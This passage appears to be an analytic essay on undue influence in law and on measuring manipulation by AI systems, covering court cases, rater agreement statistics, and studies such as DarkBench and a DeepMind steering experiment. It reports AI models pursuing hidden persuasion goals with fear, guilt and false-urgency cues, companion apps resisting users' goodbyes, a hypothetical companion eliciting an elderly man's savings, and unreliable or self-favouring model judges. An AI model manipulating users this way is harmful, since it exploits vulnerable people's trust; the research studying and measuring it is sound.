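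Scholars disagree about whether courts apply undue influence consistently. The law professor Carla Spivack wants to abolish the doctrine for wills because she thinks it fails any standard of clarity, fairness or predictability. Many scholars have assumed that judges and juries use it to protect families by overturning wills that leave money to outsiders. Horton and Weisbord tested this assumption in *The New Undue Influence*, using a dataset of nearly 7,000 recent California probate and trust cases. They found no meaningful link between the outcomes and the parties' relationship to the person who left the property.

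That is good evidence against one kind of bias but weaker evidence of consistency, because verdicts could be unrelated to family ties and still vary from judge to judge. The direct test of consistency would be to give the same case file to many judges separately, as researchers do with raters.

### Research volunteers

Research ethics committees use the term "undue influence" differently from courts. The Belmont Report (1979), a statement of ethical principles for medical and psychological research written for the US government, distinguishes it from coercion, which is an overt threat of harm to make someone comply. Undue influence is the use of an excessive or improper reward, or some other overture, for the same purpose. An offer acceptable to most people may become undue if the volunteer is especially vulnerable. The standard worry is that a large payment for testing a risky drug may tempt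 a person in debt to overlook the danger.

A court usually considers whether someone gave too much, while an ethics committee considers whether people are being offered too much. The committee does not need to find a relationship of trust, and it has to decide before anyone has signed up. The Belmont Report says that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

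The difference matters for AI. Suppose a companion app offers a lonely user three free months on the day he tries to cancel. An ethics committee might well object if it reviewed the offer as it would a payment to volunteers. A court would have no gift to set aside, because the user has paid nothing for those months.

### What makes influence undue

Lawyers have disagreed for decades about why courts intervene. Birks and Chin (1997), in *On the Nature of Undue Influence*, argue that the basis is the claimant's excessive dependence on the other person. They argue against the idea of "victimization", which implies that the other person has behaved wickedly. On their account, a court protects someone whose consent was impaired and need not find that anybody did wrong.

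Bigwood (2011), in *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, treats undue influence as the abuse of a trusted position. He draws on the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who have a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Someone with great influence over a person who trusts them has the opportunity and temptation to profit from it, and a good chance of never being found out. Courts therefore presume that the influence was abused unless the person who benefited proves otherwise. Bigwood accepts that some innocent people will lose as a result, but considers the risk worth taking to keep such relationships safe. He criticises the House of Lords for reducing the presumption to an ordinary inference from the evidence, which he thinks gives trusting people too little protection.

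*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a Court of Appeal case on undue influence, concerned Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone and could no longer get about easily. Susan Osborn, a neighbour, found him in distress outside a supermarket, helped him home and began to shop and cook for him. In September 1999, on the day he went into hospital after a fall, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. The investments were worth £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, but she never told him the total. Cashing them in exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, when he had only about £27,000 left in the bank. He died that November, and a cousin sued on behalf of his estate.

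The trial judge found that Pritler had intended the gift and that Osborn was an essentially truthful witness, and let her keep the money. The Court of Appeal ordered her to return it. Mitchell (2002) points out in *Hammond v Osborn* that the appeal judges did not think they had to find her at fault to do so. Sir Martin Nourse said that even unimpeachable conduct would not rebut the presumption of undue influence. Lord Justice Ward was willing to accept that she had done nothing reprehensible, but held that she had failed to prove that Pritler decided freely.

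If a court had to find wrongdoing before it could intervene, Ward's concession would have let Osborn keep £297,005. If impaired consent is enough, she has to return it, because Pritler never gave the gift full and informed thought. Bigwood's account can also explain the result, since he puts the burden on the recipient. It would differ from Birks and Chin's if Osborn had proved that she never took advantage of her position. That proof could save the gift on Bigwood's account, but not on Birks and Chin's if Pritler's dependence had still impaired his judgement. The case is a less clear example because Osborn lied to the estate's solicitors after Pritler's death, and Nourse thought that she had deliberately tried to conceal the gift.

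English courts have not been entirely consistent about whether undue influence is a wrong. Lord Nicholls described it as influence that someone has "misused", while the Privy Council held in 2022 that there is no need to classify it as a wrong. Even so, the rival theories lead to the same verdict in most cases, including Miss Allcard's, leaving aside her delay. This is an example of what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a result without agreeing on the reason for it. It is probably the law's most encouraging feature for anyone classifying AI influence, since it suggests that a standard can work before there is a settled theory of manipulation. But AI is likely to produce the harder cases, where nobody intended any harm.

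### An AI companion receives a gift

Suppose a 79-year-old widower pays £15 a month for an AI companion and talks to it every night for a year. It remembers his wife's name, helps him with his bills and tells him it looks forward to their conversations. One evening it mentions that the company behind it is looking for patrons, and he gives £60,000, most of his savings. His children want the money back.

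The children would first have to show a relationship of influence. An AI companion is not on the list of relationships in which courts presume influence, so they would have to prove that their father trusted or depended on it. They might well succeed, because the conversations would show how often he took its advice. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate the trust and vulnerability that fiduciary law has always required, whereas social media platforms did not. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* quotes the family-law scholar Clare Huntington, who says that people "really do experience the relationships as real" and that regulation should begin by recognising this.

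The gift easily meets the second step, since few people give most of their savings to a software company. But £15 a month is an ordinary price for company in the evening, so a court would not presume undue influence over the subscription, and the children would need direct evidence of pressure. This is sensible in a single case but leaves a large gap, because even if the companion used the same tactics to sell £15 subscriptions to a million lonely people, no single payment would call for an explanation.

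Once the burden shifts, the company has to show that the widower decided freely. It would have far more evidence than Miss Skinner had, including full transcripts of the conversations and perhaps records of how it trained the companion. Those records would hurt its case if they showed that it had rewarded the companion for donations. Otherwise, they might help to show that nobody took advantage of the widower, though a court that follows Birks and Chin might consider that irrelevant.

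The widower trusted the companion, but the companion cannot own £60,000 or appear in court, so a judge would have to decide who exercised the influence. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, while AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define. The natural answer is that the company exercised the influence through its product. A judge could also borrow from *Etridge* by treating the companion like the husband and the company like the bank, which loses its rights if it should have taken precautions and did not. The analogy is imperfect because the companion, unlike the husband, cannot be sued and was built by the company.

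Birks and Chin's theory is easier to apply here, since it requires only that the widower depended too heavily on something the company provided. A theory based on wrongdoing requires a person who misused his trust, and perhaps nobody at the company knew he existed. Marks discusses a possible solution from the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who see AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would judge them by objective standards of conduct. A court could then ask how a loyal human adviser would have behaved when the widower offered the money.

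American courts may not apply the undue influence standard to AI. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the court treated an AI companion as a product, according to TechRadar's *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*. This makes it natural to look for a design defect, as with a car, rather than ask whether somebody betrayed a user's trust.

In *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004), the Court of Appeal required independent advice to be effective in freeing the giver from the influence. A pop-up message that says "consider talking to someone you trust" would surely fail this test, particularly if the widower trusts his companion most. A second chatbot from the same company would not be independent. One from a rival company might be, but it would need information about the nightly conversations, and the widower might come to depend on it too. A human lawyer would be suitable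 for a £60,000 payment, but hardly for a £15 subscription. For small payments, the best substitute may be a waiting period, such as a week, in which the companion does not mention money and he can change his mind. But further affectionate conversation during that week might strengthen the companion's influence.

Finally, the doctrine applies to transactions. A court might use it to recover the widower's £60,000, or the price of the smoker's quitting plan if the plan was outrageously expensive. It can't restore the evenings the widower lost, and it doesn't apply when an assistant changes how someone votes, because there is nothing to return. Courts have shown that they can apply a value-based standard with some consistency, but only to a rather narrow class of decisions, and usually after the damage has become obvious.

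### Measuring something that depends on values

Researchers who want to measure AI influence have no courts to correct them, but philosophers and social scientists have proposed ways to keep value judgements open to inspection. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova discusses what she calls mixed claims, which are empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. For example, researchers can test "Long commutes reduce well-being" with surveys and statistics, but first they have to decide what counts as a life going well. "Companions that remember a user's bereavement exert more undue influence" is also a mixed claim.

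Alexandrova argues against banning such claims from science and reporting only uncontroversial variables, a policy Oppenheim might have advised. People need to know about well-being, she says, and will not learn about it from research that avoids the subject. She recommends that researchers state the value judgements in their measures, check whether these are controversial and, if so, consult the people affected. She therefore treats objectivity as a feature of the procedure. She and colleagues later used this approach with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop an account of what thriving means for people in financial hardship.

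For an AI companion, the equivalent would be to ask lonely users, their relatives and the company's critics what counts as too much influence before anyone scores conversations. The widower might surprise the researchers by being happy for the companion to encourage him to see his children more often, but objecting strongly when it mentions money.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021) apply ideas from social science to disputes about fair algorithms. They treat fairness as an essentially contested construct. A construct is something researchers have to infer because they cannot observe it directly, like socioeconomic status. Researchers who argue over rival formulas for fairness may disagree about what fairness is, and this can be hard to see in the mathematics. Jacobs and Wallach separate reliability, which is roughly whether repeated measurements give similar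 results, from validity, which is whether they capture the right thing. To assess validity, researchers have to say which understanding of a contested construct they have adopted and consider what will happen if people use the measure.

The bank's procedure after Etridge shows why reliability and validity both matter. The procedure is highly reliable, because anyone can check whether the solicitor's letter is in the file, but its validity as a measure of whether the wife agreed freely is much more doubtful.

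Wallach and colleagues extended this approach to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They distinguish a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. They argue that evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without defining the concept explicitly. For undue influence, the background concept would be everything that judges and ethics committees have meant by the term, and the explicit definition could be California's four factors. The instrument might be a form on which raters score each factor in a month of conversations. A critic could then object to the factors while accepting that the form applies them fairly, or accept the factors but object to the form.

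This gives researchers some of the benefits of an appeal, but it gives no one the authority to decide one. Two laboratories could therefore each document their definitions perfectly and still never agree.

### Whose ordinary motives?

A standard can be consistent because everyone who applies it shares the same prejudice. Allen reports that in 1887 many people in England thought that sisterhoods preyed on impressionable daughters for their money. One of the appeal judges in Miss Allcard's case called religious influence "the most dangerous and the most powerful" kind. The same judge described the test for which gifts need explaining in terms of "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". For a woman who has taken a vow of poverty, giving away her inheritance is ordinary. Whether her gift needs explaining therefore depends on whether the judge compares her with other nuns or with people in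 his own social circle.

Miss Skinner won at trial and kept the property in the end, so prejudice did not settle that case. According to Allen, English courts have decided three reported cases of religious undue influence on the merits since 1900, and the claimant won all three. Australian courts found undue influence in all six such cases decided since 2000. We cannot tell from these results alone whether the standard works well and people sue only over flagrant abuses, or whether secular judges find intense religious devotion hard to distinguish from a loss of free will.

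A similar worry arises about marriage in *Etridge*. Lord Nicholls warned judges not to condemn a husband who does only what one would expect of a "reasonable husband", and allowed him some exaggeration about the prospects of his business. A standard based on what ordinary husbands do offers little help to a wife who thinks that ordinary husbands exert too much pressure. Auchmuty's feminist rewriting of the judgment, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, begins by insisting that the problem is serious partly because "it happens a lot". If it does, the fact that some conduct is common is a poor reason to excuse it.

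The best reply is that people can criticise an open standard. Auchmuty could write a rival judgment because Lord Nicholls had published his reasons, and Horton and Weisbord could look for favouritism towards families because courts keep records. A standard with hidden values might be just as biased and much harder to challenge. But people who can criticise a standard may still be unable to change it. An English wife can at least campaign for Parliament to change the law. If a company decides what counts as an ordinary gift for users of its AI companion in dozens of countries, most of those users have no comparable way to make it reconsider.

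## Do people and models agree on which messages are manipulative?

Any company that applies one standard to millions of conversations has to rely on raters, who may be paid workers or another language model, to judge the messages. If the verdict on a message depends on which rater sees it, the standard is not judge-neutral, however carefully the company worded it.

Low agreement would not by itself support the view that "manipulative" is a moral judgement, because raters also disagree when their instructions are vague, when they are tired, or when they don't know who profits from the advice. If those are the only causes, agreement should increase with clearer definitions, more practice and more background. If manipulation is essentially contested, well-trained raters who know all the facts should still disagree, in ways that their values predict.

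The rival positions also imply predictions about how much raters will agree. If manipulation can be defined without moral terms, raters who adopt one such definition should converge. If the word covers several concepts, raters should agree more about hiddenness, falsity, pressure and harm than about whether a message is manipulative. And if a value-based standard can work as undue influence does in court, words such as "excessive" should do little to reduce agreement once raters share examples and somebody settles the hard cases.

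### Measuring agreement

Two raters who each call half of all messages manipulative at random will agree on about half of them. Researchers therefore correct for luck, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often the raters differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the full set would differ. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

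Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same ten messages. They agree that four are manipulative and four are not, and disagree on the other two, so their observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.2. Together they have used 20 labels, ten of each kind. If one label is drawn at random, ten of the remaining 19 are of the other kind, so the expected disagreement is 10/19, or 0.526. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62.

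If the same two raters label ten messages already picked out as suspicious, they might agree that eight are manipulative and split on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the messages, but 18 of the 20 labels are now "manipulative", so two labels drawn at random would differ only 18.9% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.189, or about −0.06.

The correction is fair, because Ana and Ben never agreed that a message was harmless, so they gave no evidence that they can tell harmless messages from manipulative ones. But anyone who saw only the −0.06 might think they had opposite ideas of manipulation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this effect in its own yes-or-no ratings.

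By convention, an alpha above 0.80 indicates strong agreement and one between 0.67 and 0.80 indicates acceptable agreement, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of emergency braking in cars. Some researchers instead report kappa, a family of statistics that also correct for chance agreement and usually give similar values.

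### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments it might be about whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

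- **Explicit steering.** They chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering.** They chatted with the same model, which had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or make up information.
- **No AI.** They read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

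Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The eight cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (turning people against an out-group), making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Akbulut and colleagues chose them from El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list after consulting outside experts.

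Some of the definitions require a value judgement. An appeal to fear has to stir up "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger, and scapegoating has to blame someone "unfairly". Other definitions are broader than their names suggest. An appeal to guilt counts even if the guilt is deserved. "False urgency" covers pressing someone to decide by stressing the lack of time, even if the deadline is real, so a surgeon who needs an answer tonight because a donor organ will not keep could be using a manipulative cue. The sentence about the smoker's daughter probably counts as an appeal to guilt, because it can make him feel he is wronging her by not quitting. It counts as an appeal to fear only if a rater thinks it exaggerates the danger.

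A second language model checked every response in the policy experiments for the cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common were appeals to fear or guilt, and attacks on an out-group. So a hidden goal led to some of this behaviour even without an instruction to manipulate.

More cues did not reliably mean more success. The table shows what share of the people who initially disagreed with the position presented by the model or on the cards switched sides.

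| Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but the small difference in switching between the two groups that used the AI was not statistically significant. In health, explicit steering changed more minds than either the cards or the model without explicit steering, though the team had not counted cues there. The model without explicit steering was slightly worse than the cards at strengthening existing opinions about the supplements. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, and the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. India's results differed from those of the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

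Individual cues also had mixed results. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more movement. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from June 2026, found a much clearer pattern. It had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios and scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Across models and types of scenario, the total score had a correlation of −0.89 with a measure of how well the user resisted. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user. A model trained on many texts about manipulation may give way where, according to those texts, a person would, and so reproduce the theory behind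 the scores. The human data from Akbulut and colleagues are better evidence on whether the cues work on people.

An unsuccessful guilt trip can still be manipulative, so none of this shows that the cue labels are wrong. But it does mean that researchers have to check the labels against human judgement rather than against whether the messages worked.

### How well the model judge matched people

Akbulut and colleagues tested their model judge on 499 responses from 271 conversations, with 5,401 labels from crowd workers and more from experts and the research team. For clear examples, they treated the verdicts of two to five university professors as correct. The judge was 94.8% accurate. It found about 94% of the cues, and about 93% of its flags were right.

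They then assembled a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with up to 100 for each cue. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples. The judge's accuracy against their labels was 0.573, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

Some of the fall from 0.948 to 0.573 may reflect a gap between expert and ordinary ideas of manipulation rather than the difference between easy and hard cases. The people in the comparison also changed, from professors to what seem to have been laypeople.

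To look into this, the team asked experts to label a small number of the hard cases. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.15 between the experts and the model judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues. That seems generous, because an alpha of 0.15 is much closer to chance than to the conventional minimum of 0.67, and in a small sample the gap between 0.15 and −0.046 could easily be luck.

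The −0.046 doesn't show that experts and the public have opposite ideas either. The hard set, like Ana and Ben's second batch, consisted of responses that a judge had already flagged, and Ana and Ben got −0.06 while agreeing on eight messages out of ten. Nobody has yet established that the judge can be trusted on doubtful cases, and there may be no agreed answer for it to match.

The gap between the 30.3% and the 8.8% is probably real, because the judge does not flag responses indiscriminately. In simulated conversations, it flagged 64.5% of responses under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and only 1.9% when the model just had to help someone decide. The exact percentages are less certain. A stricter judge might well have cut 8.8% to 4%, and a more lenient definition of "excessive" fear would change it again.

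Comparing experts with each other would be most useful for the dispute about contestation, because they have thought about the definitions more than anyone and should be least troubled by vagueness. Neither alpha measures agreement among experts. A gap between experts and laypeople could come from the experts' training, different values, or crowd workers reading faster.

### What other collections found

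Researchers have been asking people to label manipulation for some years. *MentalManip* (2024), an early collection of dialogues from film scripts, expected only moderate agreement because the judgement seemed very subjective. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used conversations among several people, and *CLAIM* (2025) used courtroom dialogues. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) generated conversations in which a chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic, to be persuasive or just to be helpful. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people ranked answers by how manipulative they were. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what companion apps say when a user tries to leave. The table adds a pilot from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which built an interface that warns people about manipulative tactics during a chat.

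| Collection | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Whether a film dialogue is manipulative | kappa 0.596 |
| Contro and colleagues | Whether a chatbot is manipulative | alpha 0.61 |
| Contro and colleagues | Which of seven tactics it uses | alpha 0.17 to 0.59 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Which of 11 tactics appear, if any | kappa 0.429 |
| *CLAIM* | Which of 11 courtroom techniques appear | alpha 0.41 |
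| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Which tactics appear in a chatbot's reply | kappa 0.352 to 0.486 |
| *But what is your honest answer?* | How answers rank by manipulativeness | alpha 0.20 |
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Which of six kinds of manipulative farewell appear, if any | alpha 0.91 to 1 |

Most of these figures are well above chance but below 0.67. People evidently share some idea of manipulation, but they don't agree enough for one rater's judgment to be strong evidence of whether a message is manipulative.

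Companion apps are the main exception. Two raters coded the apps' replies to users who were saying goodbye, looking for behaviour such as ignoring the user's wish to leave or pressing them to respond. Their agreement (alpha) was at least 0.91 for every app, though the score of 1 for one app, Flourish, means little because none of its replies were manipulative. So people can agree almost completely when the situation is fixed and the categories describe visible behaviour.

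The raters agreed on which behaviours occurred, but they could still have disagreed about whether those behaviours were manipulative. Two people could both see that a companion ignored a goodbye, and one might call it manipulative while the other called it clumsy. Whoever put the behaviour on the list had already made that judgement, so the raters' job was as easy as the bank clerk's after *Etridge*.

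Contro and colleagues found that raters agreed less on specific tactics than on the general label "manipulative", the reverse of what we would expect if the word covered several distinct concepts. Alpha was 0.61 for the general label but only 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging, which means undermining someone's confidence to make them seek approval. Part of the gap is statistical, because alpha tends to be low for rare labels. On Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rarity, agreement on emotional blackmail rises from 0.24 to 0.76, but no tactic scores higher than the general label's 0.80. Perhaps raters could tell that a chatbot was being manipulative more easily than they could identify the tactic. The tactics also overlap, and raters often saw negging in chatbots that were supposed to be gaslighting users.

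This somewhat weakens the case for replacing one label with several. Guilt-tripping and negging differ in kind from falsity and harm, and raters might agree more on whether a statement is false than on whether a message uses either tactic.

In Contro and colleagues' study, raters called 84% of conversations manipulative when the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75% when it was told only to be persuasive, and 10% when it was told to be helpful. A developer who writes "be persuasive" in the psychologists' sense may get text that most readers call manipulative.

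Several of these collections filtered out disagreement before anyone could study it. Contro and colleagues accepted only annotators who scored 100% on a test that included matching tactics to the researchers' definitions. *CLAIM* tried to keep only dialogues on which a majority agreed, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* analysed only replies on which both raters agreed. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but people who reject the definition on principle may never become raters, and a detector trained on the remaining examples is exposed to few disputed ones. Even on their relatively clean set, Contro and colleagues concluded that neither a small purpose-built detector nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable enough to monitor real products.

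### Judges that count differently

Models also classify the same messages differently, so replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 chatbots for "dark patterns", a designers' term for features that steer users against their own intentions. They gave each chatbot 660 prompts and had three models classify all 9,240 replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 32% of cases as dark patterns on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43% and GPT-4o 48%, so a company could cut its reported rate by a third by switching the judge from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

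The comparison between chatbots was more reliable. For example, all three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest average, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were made by other companies. There was some sign of favouritism elsewhere, because the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others when Gemini models promoted their own brand.

Kran and colleagues also compared the judges with three human annotators on 1,680 examples. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.98 for harmful content, such as an essay in praise of starvation diets. It was between 0.42 and 0.56 for "sneaking" (changing the sense of a text while claiming to tidy it up), and between 0.27 and 0.73 for sycophancy. So people and models agreed most on the category that has least to do with manipulation. It is harder to judge whether a rephrased opinion has lost its original meaning, since that depends on what the writer was trying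 to say.

The low figure for sycophancy should be read with the same caution as alpha. The Gemini judge and the humans gave the same answer in 89% of cases, but sycophancy was rare, so in most of those cases both marked it absent. When one marked it present, the other usually did not.

### What the text leaves out

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk thinks there is probably no inherent connection between the words of a message and whether it is manipulative. Someone who says "you promised to give it to me!" may be guilt-tripping a friend or just reminding them of a promise. Emotional language is also a poor guide, because many appeals to emotion are innocent and some manipulation doesn't use them. Klenk argues that classifying a message usually requires knowing the motive behind it or how it came about. If he is right, even good raters are likely to have trouble when they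 see only the text.

In Klenk's example, a health assistant looks at a man's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. The message sounds bad on any reading, but a classifier would do better if it also had information that isn't in the message, such as whether the man had asked for a strict coach, whether the assistant tells everyone the same thing, and whether the company had tried twenty messages and kept the one that sold the most diet plans.

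The pilot from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* supports him. Two of its authors independently labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately, although they had helped to design the tool. A language model given the same task barely agreed with them (kappa between 0.010 and 0.106). The team gave up on classifying text and had the manipulative chatbot write down its tactic and hidden aim before each reply, so that the interface could read the plan. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a warning outright. This method works only when the people issuing the warnings also control the chatbot.

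Yue and colleagues similarly let their judge read each model's private reasoning as well as its messages to the user. This gives the judge better evidence of motive, but a model's written reasoning may omit whatever actually drove its choice. The companies that could supply the best evidence, such as training rewards and test results, also make the models being examined.

Klenk's argument is strongest if manipulation is indifference to people's reasons, as his own theory holds. Raters need less background to apply a definition based on a message's content and likely effect. The text is also better evidence than he suggests. Contro and colleagues' raters saw only the conversations, yet they distinguished chatbots told to manipulate from helpful ones fairly well. But a chatbot told to gaslight someone is presumably not very subtle. Cases like the smoker's are harder, because the same true sentence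 could come from an assistant meant to help him quit or from one meant to get his money.

Raters can also disagree because they lack background information, which has nothing to do with their values. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* reports that three people who judged a car's emergency braking from simplified overhead replays did not always agree. The engineers suspected that a view from the driver's seat would have helped. This kind of disagreement doesn't make braking an essentially contested concept, and some disagreement about manipulation may be similar if raters have to guess why a chatbot said something.

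### A study that could separate vagueness from contestation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also classified how users responded to the chatbot, with 16 categories such as asking for sources or refusing a suggestion. Three coders worked through 30 conversations together, argued about the category boundaries and rewrote the instructions. On 20 new conversations, their alpha was 0.82. Doing the same for the chatbot's tactics might have shown whether that disagreement could be reduced as well. But requests for sources are also easier to see than attempts to exploit someone's anxieties, so the contrast between the two exercises proves little.

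A proper test could start with about a hundred messages modelled on the smoker's. Researchers would vary independently whether the adviser profits, whether the claim is true, how forceful the message is and whether following it would do harm. They should include enough innocent messages to keep alpha meaningful, and choose aims that nearly everyone shares, such as giving up smoking, so that approval of the aim doesn't distort the results.

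The raters should not have to pass a test on anybody's definition. Some weeks beforehand, they would answer questions about what they mind most in other people's influence, for instance whether they would rather have a friend who frightens them into better health or one who leaves them alone. They would then judge the messages in three rounds:

1. They see only the text and use the word "manipulative" as they ordinarily would.
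2. They see the same messages with the full background, including who profits and how the system came to choose those words.
3. They learn a detailed definition, practise on examples, discuss their mistakes and judge the messages again.

In each round, raters would see some messages again a week later, without warning. This is the simplest way to detect vagueness, because raters who are unsure where the boundary lies will often contradict their earlier answers, while those with a settled view will repeat them. If raters agree with themselves 75% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, their own inconsistency explains nearly all the disagreement between them. If they agree with themselves 95% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, they have consistent but different standards.

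A large rise in agreement in the second round would mean that missing facts were the main problem. If the disagreement persisted, the researchers could check whether the earlier answers about values predict who flags which message. They should also ask for separate ratings of hiddenness, falsity, pressure and harm. If two raters gave a message nearly the same four scores, but only the one who dislikes hidden interests more called it manipulative, they would be weighing the same features differently, as Gallie's account predicts.

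Agreement will probably rise in the third round even if the definition is bad, because people can learn to apply almost any definition. The researchers would therefore have to ask the raters afterwards whether the definition captures what they had meant by "manipulative". If nearly all of them say yes, the original word was vague and the definition has made it precise. If a third of them apply the definition perfectly but insist that it gives the wrong answer about the paid plan, the laboratory has a reliable measure, but its raters still disagree about whether it measures manipulation.

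## Does the verdict depend on whether the judge approves of the aim?

Nearly everyone wants a smoker to quit, so raters who disagree about the health assistant's messages probably don't disagree about the purpose. But when a chatbot argues about taxes or abortion, someone who calls its messages manipulative may object to the technique or may just dislike the cause. If raters confuse the two, even a definition that is neutral about aims can produce verdicts that favor one side.

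### The swap test

A swap test keeps the technique fixed, reverses the cause it serves, and checks whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a chatbot writes to parents in a town with a coal-fired power station: "One day your children will ask what you did about this." One version then asks them to sign a petition to close the station, and the other asks them to sign a petition to save it and its jobs. Researchers recruit 200 people who want it closed and 200 who want it saved, and show each version to half of each group. These invented figures are the shares who call the message manipulative:

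| Raters | Petition to close it | Petition to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Want it closed | 30% | 60% |
| Want it saved | 65% | 35% |

Raters call the message manipulative 32.5% of the time when they share its aim and 62.5% of the time when they oppose it. The swap test is meant to find this 30-point gap. A laboratory that looked only at the totals would miss it, because both versions average 47.5%. If one group were merely stricter, its figures would be higher in both columns, which would be a failure of judge-neutrality instead.

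The test doesn't work for every message. The health assistant can truthfully tell the smoker that his daughter may grow up without him, but the reversed message, urging him to smoke more, would have to exaggerate or lie to be equally frightening. Raters would be right to judge it more harshly.

### Food stamps and tax breaks

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, ran a test similar to the swap test on nudges. They gave 462 American adults descriptions of five nudges, including automatic enrolment in a programme and telling people how others behave in the same situation. Each nudge came with a randomly chosen example of its use. Two of the aims would appeal to liberals (more poor people claiming food stamps, more pupils in safe-sex classes) and two to conservatives (more high earners claiming tax breaks on investments, more pupils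 in classes on intelligent design).

Participants then had to put the example aside and rate the nudge "as a general approach to public policy". They said how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers into one score.

Three more studies used automatic enrolment only. In one, the aim stayed the same, and each participant learned that either the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced the law in question, though both had. The table shows how far the most partisan people favoured their own side, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). A shift of 0.62 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 73rd percentile.

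| Judges | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Aim of the example | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 adults | Bush or Obama | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior officials | Aim of the example | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 mayors | Aim of the example | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Experience in government evidently didn't protect the mayors from the effect, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that expert raters would be more even-handed, though the mayors' result falls short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.079). The Bush and Obama result only just reaches significance (p = 0.05), and its p-value rises to 0.12 if the analysis includes 73 people who already knew the law, for whom the president's name made no reliable difference.

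When the first two studies described nudges without giving an example or naming a president, liberals and conservatives rated them alike. General principles mattered a little, since libertarians liked all the nudges less. But when the studies gave an example, people's opinion of its aim predicted their rating of the nudge better (a correlation of 0.30) than their libertarianism did (−0.10).

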